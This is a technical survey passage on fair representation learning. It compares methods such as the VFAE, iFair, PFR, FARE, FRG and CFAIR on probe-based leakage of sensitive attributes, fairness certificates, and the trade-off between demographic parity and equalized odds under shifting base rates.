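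iFair and LFR cannot use a fairness graph, so Lahoti and colleagues gave them the same judgements as extra columns in the training data. These columns were not available for test data. A model that learned to rely on them would then have lost them when it mattered, so this may not have been much of an advantage.

The synthetic admissions data had 600 applicants for training and 400 for testing. Applicants in the advantaged group had inflated supplementary scores, such as test results. They were qualified if their academic and supplementary scores totalled at least 1, while the threshold for the other group was 0. PFR had the highest AUC, higher even than that of the original records, and the highest consistency on the fairness graph. On the neighbour graph it was about as consistent as the others.

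The AUC is high largely because the simulated judge used a separate model for each group, and these models provided the correspondence between the two groups' scores. The fairness graph was therefore consistent with the true outcomes, and following it improved the predictions.

In a version with 203 attributes, LFR was the most consistent on the fairness graph, but only because it accepted almost everyone. Its AUC was about 0.55, and Lahoti and colleagues dismissed the result as degenerate.

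The fairness graph conflicted more with the outcomes on real data. On the crime data, only PFR improved consistency on the fairness graph over the original records, but it reduced both AUC and consistency on the neighbour graph. On COMPAS, PFR did about as well as iFair and LFR on AUC and on consistency on the fairness graph. On both datasets, as Lahoti and colleagues gave the fairness graph more weight, AUC rose for the protected group and fell slightly for everyone else.

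PFR's clearest advantage on real data was in group fairness. Lahoti and colleagues report nearly equal error rates and nearly equal rates of positive predictions on both datasets, about as good on error rates as a method by Hardt and colleagues that adjusts predictions specifically to equalise them. On the crime data, however, the two results cannot both hold closely if the predictions are any good. About 35% of majority-white communities and 86% of the others count as violent. If both groups have a true-positive rate t and a false-positive rate f, their rates of positive predictions differ by

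$$(0.86 - 0.35)(t - f)$$

With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the gap is 0.31. It approaches zero only as t approaches f, when the predictions no longer distinguish violent communities from safe ones. On COMPAS the base rates are 41% and 55%, so the conflict is much milder.

### Why the results cannot be compared

The VFAE and iFair papers share two datasets, Adult and German credit. The VFAE and PFR papers share none.

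| | VFAE | iFair | PFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for s | Logistic regression, random forest | Logistic regression | None |
| Group fairness | Gaps in predictions and in average probabilities | Parity, equality of opportunity | Positive rates, error rates |
| Individual fairness | Not measured | Ten nearest neighbours | Neighbour graph, fairness graph |
| Records in Adult | 45,222 | 48,842 | Not used |
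| Records in COMPAS | Not used | 6,901 | 8,803 |
| Tuning | Penalty strength, on validation data | Grid search on AUC and consistency | Grid search with five-fold cross-validation |
| Runs | Not stated | Best of three | Average of ten |

LFR's results on Adult show how much the parity gap depends on tuning. LFR had the lowest discrimination of any method in the VFAE experiments, but in the iFair experiments its gap was 0.26, larger than the 0.19 for the original records. Lahoti and colleagues had tuned it for AUC and consistency, neither of which penalises a gap between groups. When they tuned it for consistency alone, the gap was 0.01. The choice of tuning target changed LFR's gap by 0.25, which could easily exceed any difference between the VFAE and iFair, so the gap is a poor common measure for the two.

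The same name can also refer to different formulas. Suppose a model approves 30% of one group and 20% of the other. The VFAE paper would report this as a discrimination of 0.10 and the iFair paper as a parity of 0.90. *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) would report a parity of 1.5, because it divides one rate by the other.

Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that most papers test a representation on the same outcome that guided its training. A shared measure would not fix this problem. A one-bit code containing only the predicted outcome would match the accuracy and fairness of a rich code on such a test, but it would be nearly useless for anything else. The VFAE's results on the fairness datasets are open to this objection, since the model is trained on y and tested for accuracy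 on y. iFair does not train on y, but Lahoti and colleagues used y to choose its settings. Zemel and colleagues did test LFR on a new outcome. They trained it to predict income in Adult without the age column, then used the codes to predict age. Compared with predicting age from the records, accuracy fell by less than 7% and discrimination by more than 97%.

Lahoti and colleagues cite the VFAE in the iFair paper but do not test it, and they do not use it as a baseline for PFR. Later papers that test the VFAE, such as *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022) and *Privacy for Fairness* (2024), compare it with other group fairness methods but not with the pairwise ones.

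*Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* comes closest to a direct test, because it measures both parity and consistency for a distribution-matching method. The method, NRL, trains an autoencoder and penalises the earthmover distance between the groups' codes. On four datasets, it did better than LFR on both measures. But NRL's encoder in these tests was linear, which limits how far it can separate two similar people, and the consistency measure used only each person's nearest neighbour. The VFAE's encoder is non-linear and reads s, so it could treat similar people less alike.

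## What later tests by others found

In one later experiment, neural-network probes recovered sex from VFAE codes with 88% accuracy. A much larger study found that a heavy enough penalty can prevent strong probes from recovering the sensitive variable from VFAE codes. Other researchers have tested MMD penalties in models without an autoencoder, or developed certificates that limit the unfairness of future predictors. None of these tests includes iFair or PFR.

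### Fresh probes on VFAE codes

Moyer and colleagues trained the VFAE alongside their own method and an adversarial method that Xie and colleagues published in 2017. They then trained new probes on each set of codes, using neural networks with zero to three hidden layers. A probe with no hidden layers is a logistic regression.

Testing with new probes matters most for adversarial methods, because an encoder can learn to fool the one adversary it trains against. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that even when the adversary performed at chance level during training, classifiers trained afterwards did substantially better on the same data. Moyer and colleagues found the same with Xie and colleagues' method.

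The table shows the results on Adult, together with those that Sinigaglia and colleagues published for FmCF in 2025.

| Method | Accuracy on income | Probe's accuracy on sex | Parity gap that the probe proves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing | 75.2% | 67.5% | 0 |
| VFAE | 84.2% | 88.2% | 0.64 |
| Xie and colleagues | 83.1% | 88.8% | 0.66 |
| Moyer and colleagues | 84.2% | 77.6% | 0.31 |
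| FmCF | 85.0% | 67.8% | 0.01 |

The last column is calculated from the probe's accuracy. If a probe with 88.2% accuracy classifies every man correctly, it must classify (0.882 − 0.675)/0.325, or 64%, of the women correctly. A lender who approved everyone the probe labels a man would then approve all the men and 36% of the women, a gap of 64 percentage points. Any other division of the errors between men and women gives a larger gap.

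The 2025 table's figures for the three older methods match the 2018 figures to the last digit. They almost certainly come from the same experiment, so the table does not independently confirm the VFAE result. That experiment and the comparison with FmCF each tested a competitor's method.

On the German credit dataset, the probe's accuracy on VFAE codes was 71.7%, slightly below the 72.5% from guessing. Sinigaglia and colleagues also repeat the 71.7% figure, but they describe the sensitive variable as gender, while Moyer and colleagues describe it as age. The comparison by Sinigaglia and colleagues on this dataset may therefore mix two different tasks.

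### Why a probe near guessing level can mislead

When one group is larger than the other, the parity gap can be large even if a probe does no better than always guessing the larger group. Suppose all women and 49% of men have the code 1, and the other men have the code 0. Men make up 67.5% of the population, so they slightly outnumber women even at code 1. The most accurate probe always predicts "man" and is right 67.5% of the time. But a lender who approves only people with code 0 approves 51% of men and no women.

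Measured by balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight, a probe that answers "man" for code 0 and "woman" for code 1 scores 75.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sinigaglia and colleagues also report balanced accuracies on Adult. Deep neural networks reached about 57% on the codes of both FmCF and FmSS, so a parity gap of at least 0.13 is possible. Income accuracy was again 85.0%, so these may be the same encoders that looked nearly perfect in the other comparison. For three adversarial methods, balanced accuracy rose from 67–72% with probes like those used in training to 75–85% with larger networks.

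### Why the two VFAE results differ

Louizos and colleagues had found that probes could predict the sensitive variable from VFAE codes on Adult no better than guessing. Both experiments almost certainly used sex as the sensitive variable, although the original paper mentions age, so a difference in that variable does not explain the conflicting results.

The strength of the probes probably explains part of the difference between the original and later results. Moyer and colleagues reproduced the original result with logistic regression, but deeper probes recovered far more information about the sensitive attribute. Louizos and colleagues had also used a random forest, but forests miss some patterns that neural networks find.

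For example, suppose every coordinate of the code follows a standard Gaussian in both groups, but the first two coordinates always have the same sign for men and opposite signs for women. Logistic regression cannot use this pattern, and a decision tree gains nothing by splitting on either coordinate alone. A small neural network can learn the pattern and identify everyone's sex.

The MMD penalty would barely detect this pattern either. With 50 coordinates and a kernel width of 100, as in earlier examples, the squared MMD is 0.0002. For two groups of 50 people drawn from the same distribution, small-batch bias makes the expected estimate about a hundred times as large.

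Probe strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the plotted codes also look different. Men and women were practically indistinguishable in the codes plotted by Louizos and colleagues, but the VFAE codes plotted by Moyer and colleagues form some regions that contain only women.

Tuning could explain this. The VFAE was 84.2% accurate on income in the later experiment, compared with about 81% in the original. A weaker penalty would produce codes that reveal more about both income and sex. Moyer and colleagues tuned the models on validation data, but they do not report the weight of the MMD penalty. They also used 30 coordinates, whereas the original model for Adult had 50.

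Another possibility is that Moyer and colleagues gave their probes the mean of the encoder's distribution for each person, rather than a random sample from it. Louizos and colleagues used random samples, but Moyer and colleagues do not say which they used. Using means would make both income and sex easier to predict, so the published results are consistent with either this explanation or a weak penalty.

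### A re-evaluation with 225,000 models

The largest re-evaluation supports the idea that the penalty's strength matters. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, a bank marketing dataset, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose the two states because linear models predicted race poorly there, while stronger models did much better.

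For each method and dataset, the procedure was as follows.

1. Split the data at random into training and test sets, 15 times.
2. For each split, try 100 combinations of settings with three-fold cross-validation, and keep the one that best predicts the outcome without a fairness penalty.
3. Retrain the model with that combination at 11 penalty strengths, from γ = 0 to γ = 1.
4. Use automated machine learning, which chooses and tunes a classifier by itself, to predict s from each set of codes.

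The search in the second step accounted for 216,000 of the roughly 225,000 models. The third step produced 7,920 sets of codes, and the software trained 14 probes on each set, about 110,000 in total.

At high penalty strengths, the probes performed close to chance on codes from the VFAE, from ICVAE (the autoencoder of Moyer and colleagues), and from BinaryMI and DetBinaryMI, which turn each code into near-binary values. They performed well above chance at many or all settings on codes from the other four methods: LFR, an adversarial classifier, NVP (which is based on invertible networks) and Deep Domain Confusion.

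Deep Domain Confusion is the most informative comparison for the VFAE because both penalise the MMD between groups. The main difference, according to Cerrato and colleagues, is that the VFAE's codes are random, while Deep Domain Confusion always gives a record the same code. But the VFAE also has a decoder and a KL term, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of noise. Noise is not essential for hiding s, since DetBinaryMI does so by rounding.

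Cerrato and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem. If every layer of a network maps different inputs to different outputs, nobody has lost any information about s by the last layer, because the original record is still recoverable in principle:

$$I(z; s) = I(x; s)$$

The theorem does not cover every deterministic network. For example, a layer whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same code. But for a finite dataset, almost any choice of weights gives different records different codes. Cerrato and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe may be unable to find the information that remains, and that computers round numbers. The earlier codes 0 and 0.01 illustrate their concern, since they are very close but perfectly separable.

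Two features of the study limit what it establishes about the VFAE. Cerrato and colleagues chose each model's settings without the fairness penalty and then kept them fixed. Their loss also gives the outcome a weight of 1 − γ, so at γ = 1 it no longer rewards useful predictions. Hiding s when γ is near 1 may therefore also remove much of the information about the outcome.

The result for LFR may be partly due to the software. Cerrato and colleagues think the original method assigns each person to a prototype at random, but the AIF360 library's version, which they tested, returns the same continuous values every time.

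Three of the eight methods, BinaryMI, DetBinaryMI and NVP, were the testers' own. But they reported that NVP failed to hide s, which makes this test more neutral than those published with a single new method.

The methods differed much less in the fairness of their decisions than in how well they hid s. On COMPAS, for example, the adversarial classifier had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but its codes still revealed race. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor can look fair because the outcome correlates with s, so predicting the outcome badly also reduces the difference between the groups.

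### Distribution penalties outside autoencoders

Tests of other models show that matching a distribution helps only if it is the right distribution. In *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) repeated experiments with FairCLIP, a method for training CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. FairCLIP trains CLIP on eye scans and clinical notes, and penalises the Sinkhorn distance, an approximation to the earthmover distance, between a group's match scores and everyone's. The trained model is then used to detect glaucoma.

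The penalty reduced the distances but did not reliably make the predictions fairer. With ordinary training, the distance from the overall distribution was about 4,800 for Asian patients and 12,200 for Black patients. Training with the race penalty reduced both to about 30, but the parity gap across races rose from 8.8 to 11.8 points and the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.66. The gaps varied by about 6 points between runs, so the increase may be due to chance. With the corresponding penalties, the gap also rose for gender but fell for ethnicity and language.

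A likely reason is that the penalty and the decision use different scores. The penalty compares each scan with the patient's own clinical note. To detect glaucoma, the model compares the scan with two fixed phrases, "A photo of glaucoma" and "A photo of non-glaucoma". Matching the groups on the first score does not ensure that they match on the others.

Bakker and colleagues also found that the official code differed from the published formula and used the test set to select models. In a corrected version, they replaced the Sinkhorn distance with an MMD, using either a Gaussian or a Laplacian kernel. With either kernel, the penalty changed neither the model's performance nor the measured distances between the distributions it was supposed to match. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a smaller MMD would have made decisions fairer.

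Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compared MMD with their own penalty and three others, each added to an ordinary neural network. Their penalty uses the same three kernel averages as MMD. If A and B are the average kernel values within the two groups and C is the average between them, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = A + B - 2C, \qquad D_{\text{CS}} = \log A + \log B - 2 \log C$$

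For the codes {0, 2} and {1, 1} from the earlier example, A is 0.509, B is 1 and C is 0.368. The squared MMD is 0.77 and the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is 1.32. If all three averages were a thousand times smaller, the squared MMD would also be a thousand times smaller, but the divergence would not change.

The table gives their average results over ten splits of Adult, with sex as the sensitive variable. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

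| Penalty | Accuracy | Parity gap | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Difference in average predictions | 82.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| MMD between hidden codes | 81.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Kernel measure of dependence (HSIC) | 82.9 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Mutual information | 81.8 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

MMD reduced the parity gap by 85%, about as much as the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty, but its accuracy was lower and its gap in true-positive rates was much larger. It never had the smallest parity gap on Adult, COMPAS or a newer census income dataset, whether the sensitive variable was gender or race. On Adult and the newer census data, even simply penalising the difference in average predictions gave a smaller gap.

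The comparison puts MMD at a disadvantage because its penalty acts on a hidden layer, while the other penalties act directly on the predictions, which determine the parity gap. Penalising the hidden layer could protect people if someone later reused its codes for another task, but Liu and colleagues did not test that. They also report MMD's parity gap on COMPAS by gender as above 14 points in the text but 3.1 in the table.

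### Certificates for groups

A probe gives only a lower bound on the worst parity gap, while a certificate gives an upper bound meant to hold for every downstream predictor.

*Fair Normalizing Flows*, by Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2022), obtains an upper bound on the parity gap by making the encoder invertible. The method trains a separate encoder for each group. If the probability density of the records is known, the density of the codes can be calculated exactly. For example, an encoder that doubles a single number halves its density. The best possible probe is then also known, because it assigns each code to the group in which that code is more likely. Its balanced accuracy on a sample of codes, plus a margin for sampling error, determines the upper bound.

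In practice, the certificate is only as reliable as the estimate of the records' density. The method also needs the sensitive attribute s for every new applicant. Sinigaglia and colleagues found that FmCF matched or improved on the method's trade-off between accuracy and fairness on four datasets, although FmCF has no such certificate.

FARE, which Jovanović and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids density estimation by allowing only a limited number of codes. Suppose there are two codes, A and B, and the held-out data include 1,000 men and 1,000 women. If 52% of the men and 48% of the women have code A, the estimated total variation distance is 0.04. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts both percentages within 4.7 points of their true values with 95% confidence. No predictor that uses only these codes can then have a gap above about 0.13. With 10,000 people in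 each group, the limit would be 0.07.

A few codes can describe only a few kinds of people. More codes would preserve more detail but require more data for an equally tight certificate.

### FRG: a limit chosen in advance

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a three-step framework that lets the data owner choose the largest acceptable parity gap, ε, and the acceptable probability of exceeding it, δ.

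1. **Candidate.** FRG sets aside part of the training data, 10% in the experiments, and trains an encoder on the rest. The basic version maximises the same bound as the simplest VFAE. Instead of an MMD penalty, it has a constraint that the encoder should be likely to pass the final test.
2. **Adversary.** A new classifier learns to predict s from the candidate's codes.
3. **Confidence bound.** FRG applies the adversary to the held-out people and calculates an upper confidence limit for the gap between the groups' predictions. If the limit is at most ε, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It does not test another candidate on the same data, because repeated attempts would eventually let an unfair encoder pass by luck.

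Suppose the held-out data contain 1,000 pairs, each with one man and one woman, and the adversary classifies 53% of the men and 49% of the women as men. The estimated gap is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.022. For δ = 0.1, the upper limit is 0.04 + 1.645 × 0.022, or about 0.077. The encoder would pass with ε = 0.08 but not with ε = 0.04.

The guarantee assumes that the adversary finds the largest possible gap. If it finds a gap of 0.04 when a better classifier could find one of 0.20, more held-out data will make the estimate of 0.04 more precise but won't correct it. FRG therefore has the same main weakness as an ordinary probe, although it handles sampling error properly.

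The adversary must also maximise the right quantity. Luo and colleagues prove that the gap equals |Cov(ŷ, s)|/Var(s), where Cov is the covariance, so an optimal adversary maximises the covariance between its answers and s. An adversary that maximises accuracy might answer "man" for everyone, as in the earlier example with unequal groups, and find no gap even though a gap of 0.51 is possible.

Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six methods on Adult, Heritage Health and Californian census data. They trained each method on 20 random training sets and tested whether the parity gap stayed below each chosen limit.

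| Method | Approach | Result on the main prediction tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | Adversary | Often exceeded the limit |
| ICVAE | VAE with a mutual-information penalty | Usually within the limit on Adult and Heritage Health |
| LMIFR | VAE-based limits on mutual information | Often exceeded the limit |
| CFAIR | Balanced error rates | Often exceeded the limit |
| FCRL | Contrastive estimates of information | Often exceeded the limit |
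| FARE | Limited number of codes | Usually within the limit |

FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs and found a solution in at least 90%. It usually had a higher AUC than ICVAE and FARE, especially when the limit was strict. FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the limit Luo and colleagues wanted.

LAFTR, LMIFR, CFAIR and FCRL exceeded the limit on test data even when they had met it on validation data. When the task was to predict s itself, ICVAE also exceeded the limit more often. FRG and FARE still stayed within it.

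These results again come from the developers of one of the methods. Twenty runs also give only a rough check of a 10% failure rate, because a method that fails 20% of the time would still have two or fewer failures in about a fifth of such 20-run tests.

None of the six competing methods uses MMD, so the experiment does not show how the VFAE would perform. However, the final test does not depend on the encoder's training method. A data owner could apply it to a VFAE with an MMD penalty, or to iFair, using data on people outside the encoder's training set.

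### Certificates for individuals

Certificates for individual fairness concern whether one person would get the same decision as everyone similar to them. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) defines similarity by a rule. For example, two applicants might count as similar if they differ only in sex and in age by at most two years.

The data owner first proves that everyone similar to a given applicant has a code within a small range around that applicant's. The lender then proves that the predictor makes the same decision for all codes in that range. Suppose Anna's code is 0.40 and everyone similar to her has a code between 0.35 and 0.45. A lender with a cut-off at 0.50 can certify that they all get the same decision, but a lender with a cut-off at 0.43 cannot, because that cut-off falls inside the range.

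This certificate can therefore cover hard cut-offs, unlike the earlier Lipschitz guarantee, but only for people far enough from the cut-off. It applies to everyone who satisfies the rule, including hypothetical people who are not in the data.

Changing an attribute such as skin tone in a photograph alters many pixels at once, so a simple rule about columns does not work for photographs. LASSI, which Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a generative model to produce variations of a photograph, which it treats as similar individuals. It then averages the outputs over random noise, a technique called smoothing, and derives a limit that holds with high probability.

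| Method | What it certifies | Predictors covered | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Normalizing Flows | Parity gap | Any that use only the code | Accurate density estimates |
| FARE | Parity gap | Any that use only the code | Same population as the held-out data |
| FRG | Parity gap | Any that use only the code | Near-optimal adversary and same population |
| Ruoss and colleagues | Same decision for everyone similar to a given person | Predictors that the user also certifies | A suitable similarity rule |
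| LASSI | Same decision for generated variations of an image | Smoothed predictors | A generative model that captures the relevant variations |

As with the guarantees discussed earlier, a certificate for groups does not imply one for individuals, or the reverse.

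## What removing group information does to error rates

When two groups have different base rates, decisions that satisfy demographic parity cannot also have equal error rates unless they are independent of the outcome. An encoder that completely hides the sensitive variable therefore creates a gap in error rates. A 2026 study measured this effect by varying the base rates. Matching the groups only among people with the same outcome avoided most of this gap, but it requires reliable outcome labels.

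### Matching within outcome classes

The VFAE's penalty compares all the men with all the women. The alternative is to compare men and women who repaid, and separately those who defaulted, so that

$$p(z \mid s = 0, y) = p(z \mid s = 1, y) \quad \text{for each outcome } y$$

If codes are matched across groups within each outcome, every predictor that uses only those codes satisfies equalized odds, for the same reason that overall matching gives parity. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, pursue this matching with CFAIR, which trains one adversary for each outcome. They prove that under equalized odds the parity gap cannot exceed the difference in base rates. This follows from the formula used earlier for the crime data, in which the gap is that difference multiplied by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates.

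Equalized odds does not guarantee equal overall error rates. In Adult, the groups' base rates differ by 0.196. If a predictor wrongly approves 10% of low earners and wrongly refuses 40% of high earners in both groups, their overall error rates differ by 0.196 × 0.30, or 0.06. CFAIR reduces this difference by giving both outcomes equal weight in training. At its strongest setting on Adult, it nearly eliminated a difference of about 0.12, but total error rose. On COMPAS, where the outcomes are more balanced, it lost less accuracy than the other fair methods.

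An MMD penalty can also compare groups within each class, as in one version of MMD-B-Fair, but each comparison then includes fewer people. A batch of 100 from Adult contains fewer than four high-earning women on average. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) reports that a within-class MMD penalty was less stable on chest X-rays than an MMD penalty on reweighted data.

### Changing the base rates on purpose

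*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compared overall matching, matching within classes and ordinary training. The comparison used five tabular datasets and two tasks on the CheXpert chest X-rays: detecting fluid in the lungs (oedema) and detecting an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly).

The tabular experiments used four versions of each dataset. One kept the natural base rates, one equalised them, and the other two omitted 50% or 75% of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate. With seven penalty strengths, two network sizes, two sets of attributes and three random starts, plus baselines, this took 1,800 runs. The X-ray experiments took another 60. Five kinds of probe were then used to test whether the sensitive variable could be recovered: logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and three neural networks.

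The tabular models were Fair Normalizing Flows, the invertible encoders described earlier, not VAEs. The proofs about exact matching apply to any encoder, but the measured effects may differ in size for the VFAE.

The conflict is clearest in the Dutch census data, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation. After Parikh and colleagues removed half of the positive cases among women, the base rates were 20% for women and 62% for men.

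| Training | AUC | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Best probe's AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Overall matching | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Matching within classes | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.68 |

Parity would produce the larger odds gap even if every outcome were known in advance, as with the lender who approved 45 men and 45 women. If a predictor labels 41 of every 100 people in each group as positive, its true-positive rates are at best 1 for women and 41/62, or 0.66, for men, a gap of 0.34.

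Overall matching also distorted the predicted probabilities. Women and men received almost the same average prediction, about 0.4, so the model overestimated women's chances and underestimated men's by 22 percentage points each.

Part of the accuracy loss came from matching the whole code. When Parikh and colleagues matched only the final score, the parity gap was again about 0.01, but the AUC was 0.81 instead of 0.71. The odds gap was still 0.26. A data owner who wants codes that are safe for any predictor therefore loses more accuracy than a lender who needs parity in one decision.

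### How general the result is

The next table gives the equalized odds gap and AUC for all seven tasks after removing half of the positive cases from the group with the lower base rate.

| Task | Gap: ordinary | Gap: overall | Gap: within classes | AUC: ordinary | AUC: overall | AUC: within classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
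| US crime data | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Oedema | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Overall matching widened the odds gap on four tasks but narrowed it on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. The X-ray results suggest that matching helped where ordinary training had made the model rely on group information more than the base rates justified. For oedema, the base rates differed by about 0.10 between the sexes. A predictor with equalized odds and an AUC of 0.83 would have a parity gap of roughly 0.05, but ordinary training produced a gap of 0.15. Overall matching cut the odds gap to 0.02 at half strength, but the gap rose again to 0.05 at nearly full strength.

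The tabular results also depend on the cut-off. The table uses the cut-off that maximised the difference between true- and false-positive rates on validation data. With a cut-off of 0.5, overall matching had an odds gap of only 0.06 on Adult, because the model predicted few positives, but the gap was still 0.22 on the Dutch data.

The evidence for matching within classes is weaker than these averages suggest. The appendix separately lists individual runs with odds gaps of 0.06 to 0.07 on the Dutch data, slightly worse than ordinary training, and 0.41 to 0.48 on Adult instead of 0.08. Those runs also hid sex less well within classes, so they may come from different settings. The individual runs for overall matching agree with the averages.

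### MMD on the chest X-rays

The appendix also describes a smaller experiment with MMD penalties, using one random start and natural base rates for oedema. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.84 for the disease and 0.96 for a probe predicting sex. Five models trained with an MMD penalty had disease AUCs of 0.80 to 0.82 and probe AUCs of 0.51 to 0.65. Only one of the five, which had a two-dimensional code, met the study's standard for hiding sex.

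Three models combined an MMD penalty with a variational bottleneck, which makes the codes random, as in the VFAE. These models hid sex better, with probe AUCs of 0.50 to 0.54, and their disease AUCs were about 0.80. But they passed only when the probe used one random code per patient, and failed when it used the average code or repeated draws. The earlier example with 10,000 draws illustrated this weakness.

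These results cover disease detection and probes. They show that an MMD penalty can hide information about sex with some loss of accuracy, but they don't include gaps in error rates, so they don't show whether the penalty narrows or widens those gaps.

### What happens when base rates change later

A group's codes are a mixture of the codes of its positive and negative cases:

$$p(z \mid s) = \pi_s \, p(z \mid s, y = 1) + (1 - \pi_s) \, p(z \mid s, y = 0)$$

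Changing a group's base rate πₛ changes its overall distribution of codes, but not the distributions among its positive and negative cases. Suppose that 33% of women and 33% of men are positive cases, and that in both groups 90% of positive cases and 20% of negative cases have code 1. Then 43% of each group have code 1. If the women's base rate falls to 11%, only 28% of women have code 1. A predictor that approves everyone with code 1 now has a parity gap of 0.15, but its true- and false-positive rates are still 0.9 and 0.2 in both groups.

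Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and then evaluated them on data with increasingly unequal ones. With overall matching, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With matching within classes, the odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, but the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

The argument assumes that people with the same outcome in the same group still have similar records. It fails if, for example, doctors start diagnosing one group later, when the disease looks different. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies which fairness criteria still hold when only the base rates change, and proposes estimating the new rates before choosing the predictor's cut-offs.

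### When hiding the group improves accuracy

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that removing group information cannot make predictions more accurate for each group when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. If ordinary training would encode the group information, that information must help to predict the training labels. It then helps equally on the test data, so removing it reduces performance. The proof assumes that each record divides into features caused by the outcome and features caused by the group, and that ordinary training ignores useless features.

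Removal might still help if the training data contain a bias that is absent later. To test this, Jones and colleagues introduced three biases into five medical image datasets, each affecting half of the positive cases in one group:

- **Prevalence:** they deleted the cases.
- **Presentation:** they made the images less sharp.
- **Annotation:** they relabelled the cases as negative.

One study compared ordinary training with an adversarial method and with CFAIR's within-class matching in 660 runs. On unaltered data, the adversarial method never clearly improved accuracy for either group. When models were trained on biased data and tested on unaltered data, it helped the disadvantaged group mainly under the presentation bias, and only if the group was easy to recognise from the images. When the group was hard to recognise, removing group information made predictions worse for both groups. Within-class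 matching showed the same trends, so it is not a general remedy for biased data.

### The case for parity

Those who favour parity mainly reply that the labels may be biased. *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (2018) argues that biased training labels are wrong when judged against a classifier that satisfies parity. *How to be fair?* (2024) adds that if a fair world would have equal rates, an accurate model of that world satisfies parity, so parity no longer conflicts with accuracy.

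Suppose 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay a loan, but the records wrongly list 20 of those 40 women as defaulters. A model that reproduces the records approves 40 men and 20 women. It satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels, although it refuses 20 women who would repay. The correct decisions satisfy parity but appear to violate equalized odds, because 20 of the 80 women listed as defaulters get loans and none of the 60 men listed as defaulters do.

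This reply depends on the true rates being equal. If only 30 women would repay, the correct decisions violate parity too. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) finds that equal opportunity, which requires only equal true-positive rates, works better for this kind of label bias. In the example, all women listed as repaying really would repay, so the correct decisions approve everyone with a positive label in both groups. Under certain conditions on the data and the bias, a classifier trained with this constraint recovers the best decision rule, whereas parity and equalized odds are inadequate. An encoder could apply the same idea by matching the groups only among people with positive labels.

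Jones and colleagues also found that removing group information brought little benefit when they mislabelled positive cases, which weakens the case for removal as a way to correct for biased labels. But they measured accuracy, and someone may want parity for another reason, such as giving a historically excluded group equal access.

Parikh and colleagues advise against overall matching unless base rates are nearly equal. They think it may be useful with a weak penalty, or for adapting a model to a new population without outcome labels. For supervised tasks, they prefer matching within classes, or adjusting cut-offs if the codes need not match. In general, they aim to keep only as much group information as accurate and fair prediction requires.

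Matching within classes has its own drawbacks. It gives the groups the same distribution of codes even if one group's patients are sicker when diagnosed. It also protects only predictions of the outcome used in training, so it is less useful to a data owner who does not know what users will predict.

### What this means for pairwise methods

iFair does not force the groups' distributions to match, so the argument against overall matching does not apply to it directly. But preserving distances does not guarantee equal error rates either. iFair tends to preserve differences such as the women's shorter careers in the earlier example, and a predictor that rewards experience will then miss more of the women who would repay. In the original experiments on Adult, iFair narrowed the parity gap but made true-positive rates less equal.

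If only the base rates changed, a trained iFair model's odds gap would stay the same. This is true of any fixed encoder and predictor that treat each record the same way after the change, because error rates within a group depend only on how features are distributed among its positive cases and among its negative cases.

PFR can come closer to matching the groups overall if its fairness graph links people of equal rank across groups. In the shifted Dutch data, a perfect ranking would pair 42% of women with men who have a different outcome. Linking people of equal rank only when they have the same outcome would be closer to matching the groups within each outcome class.

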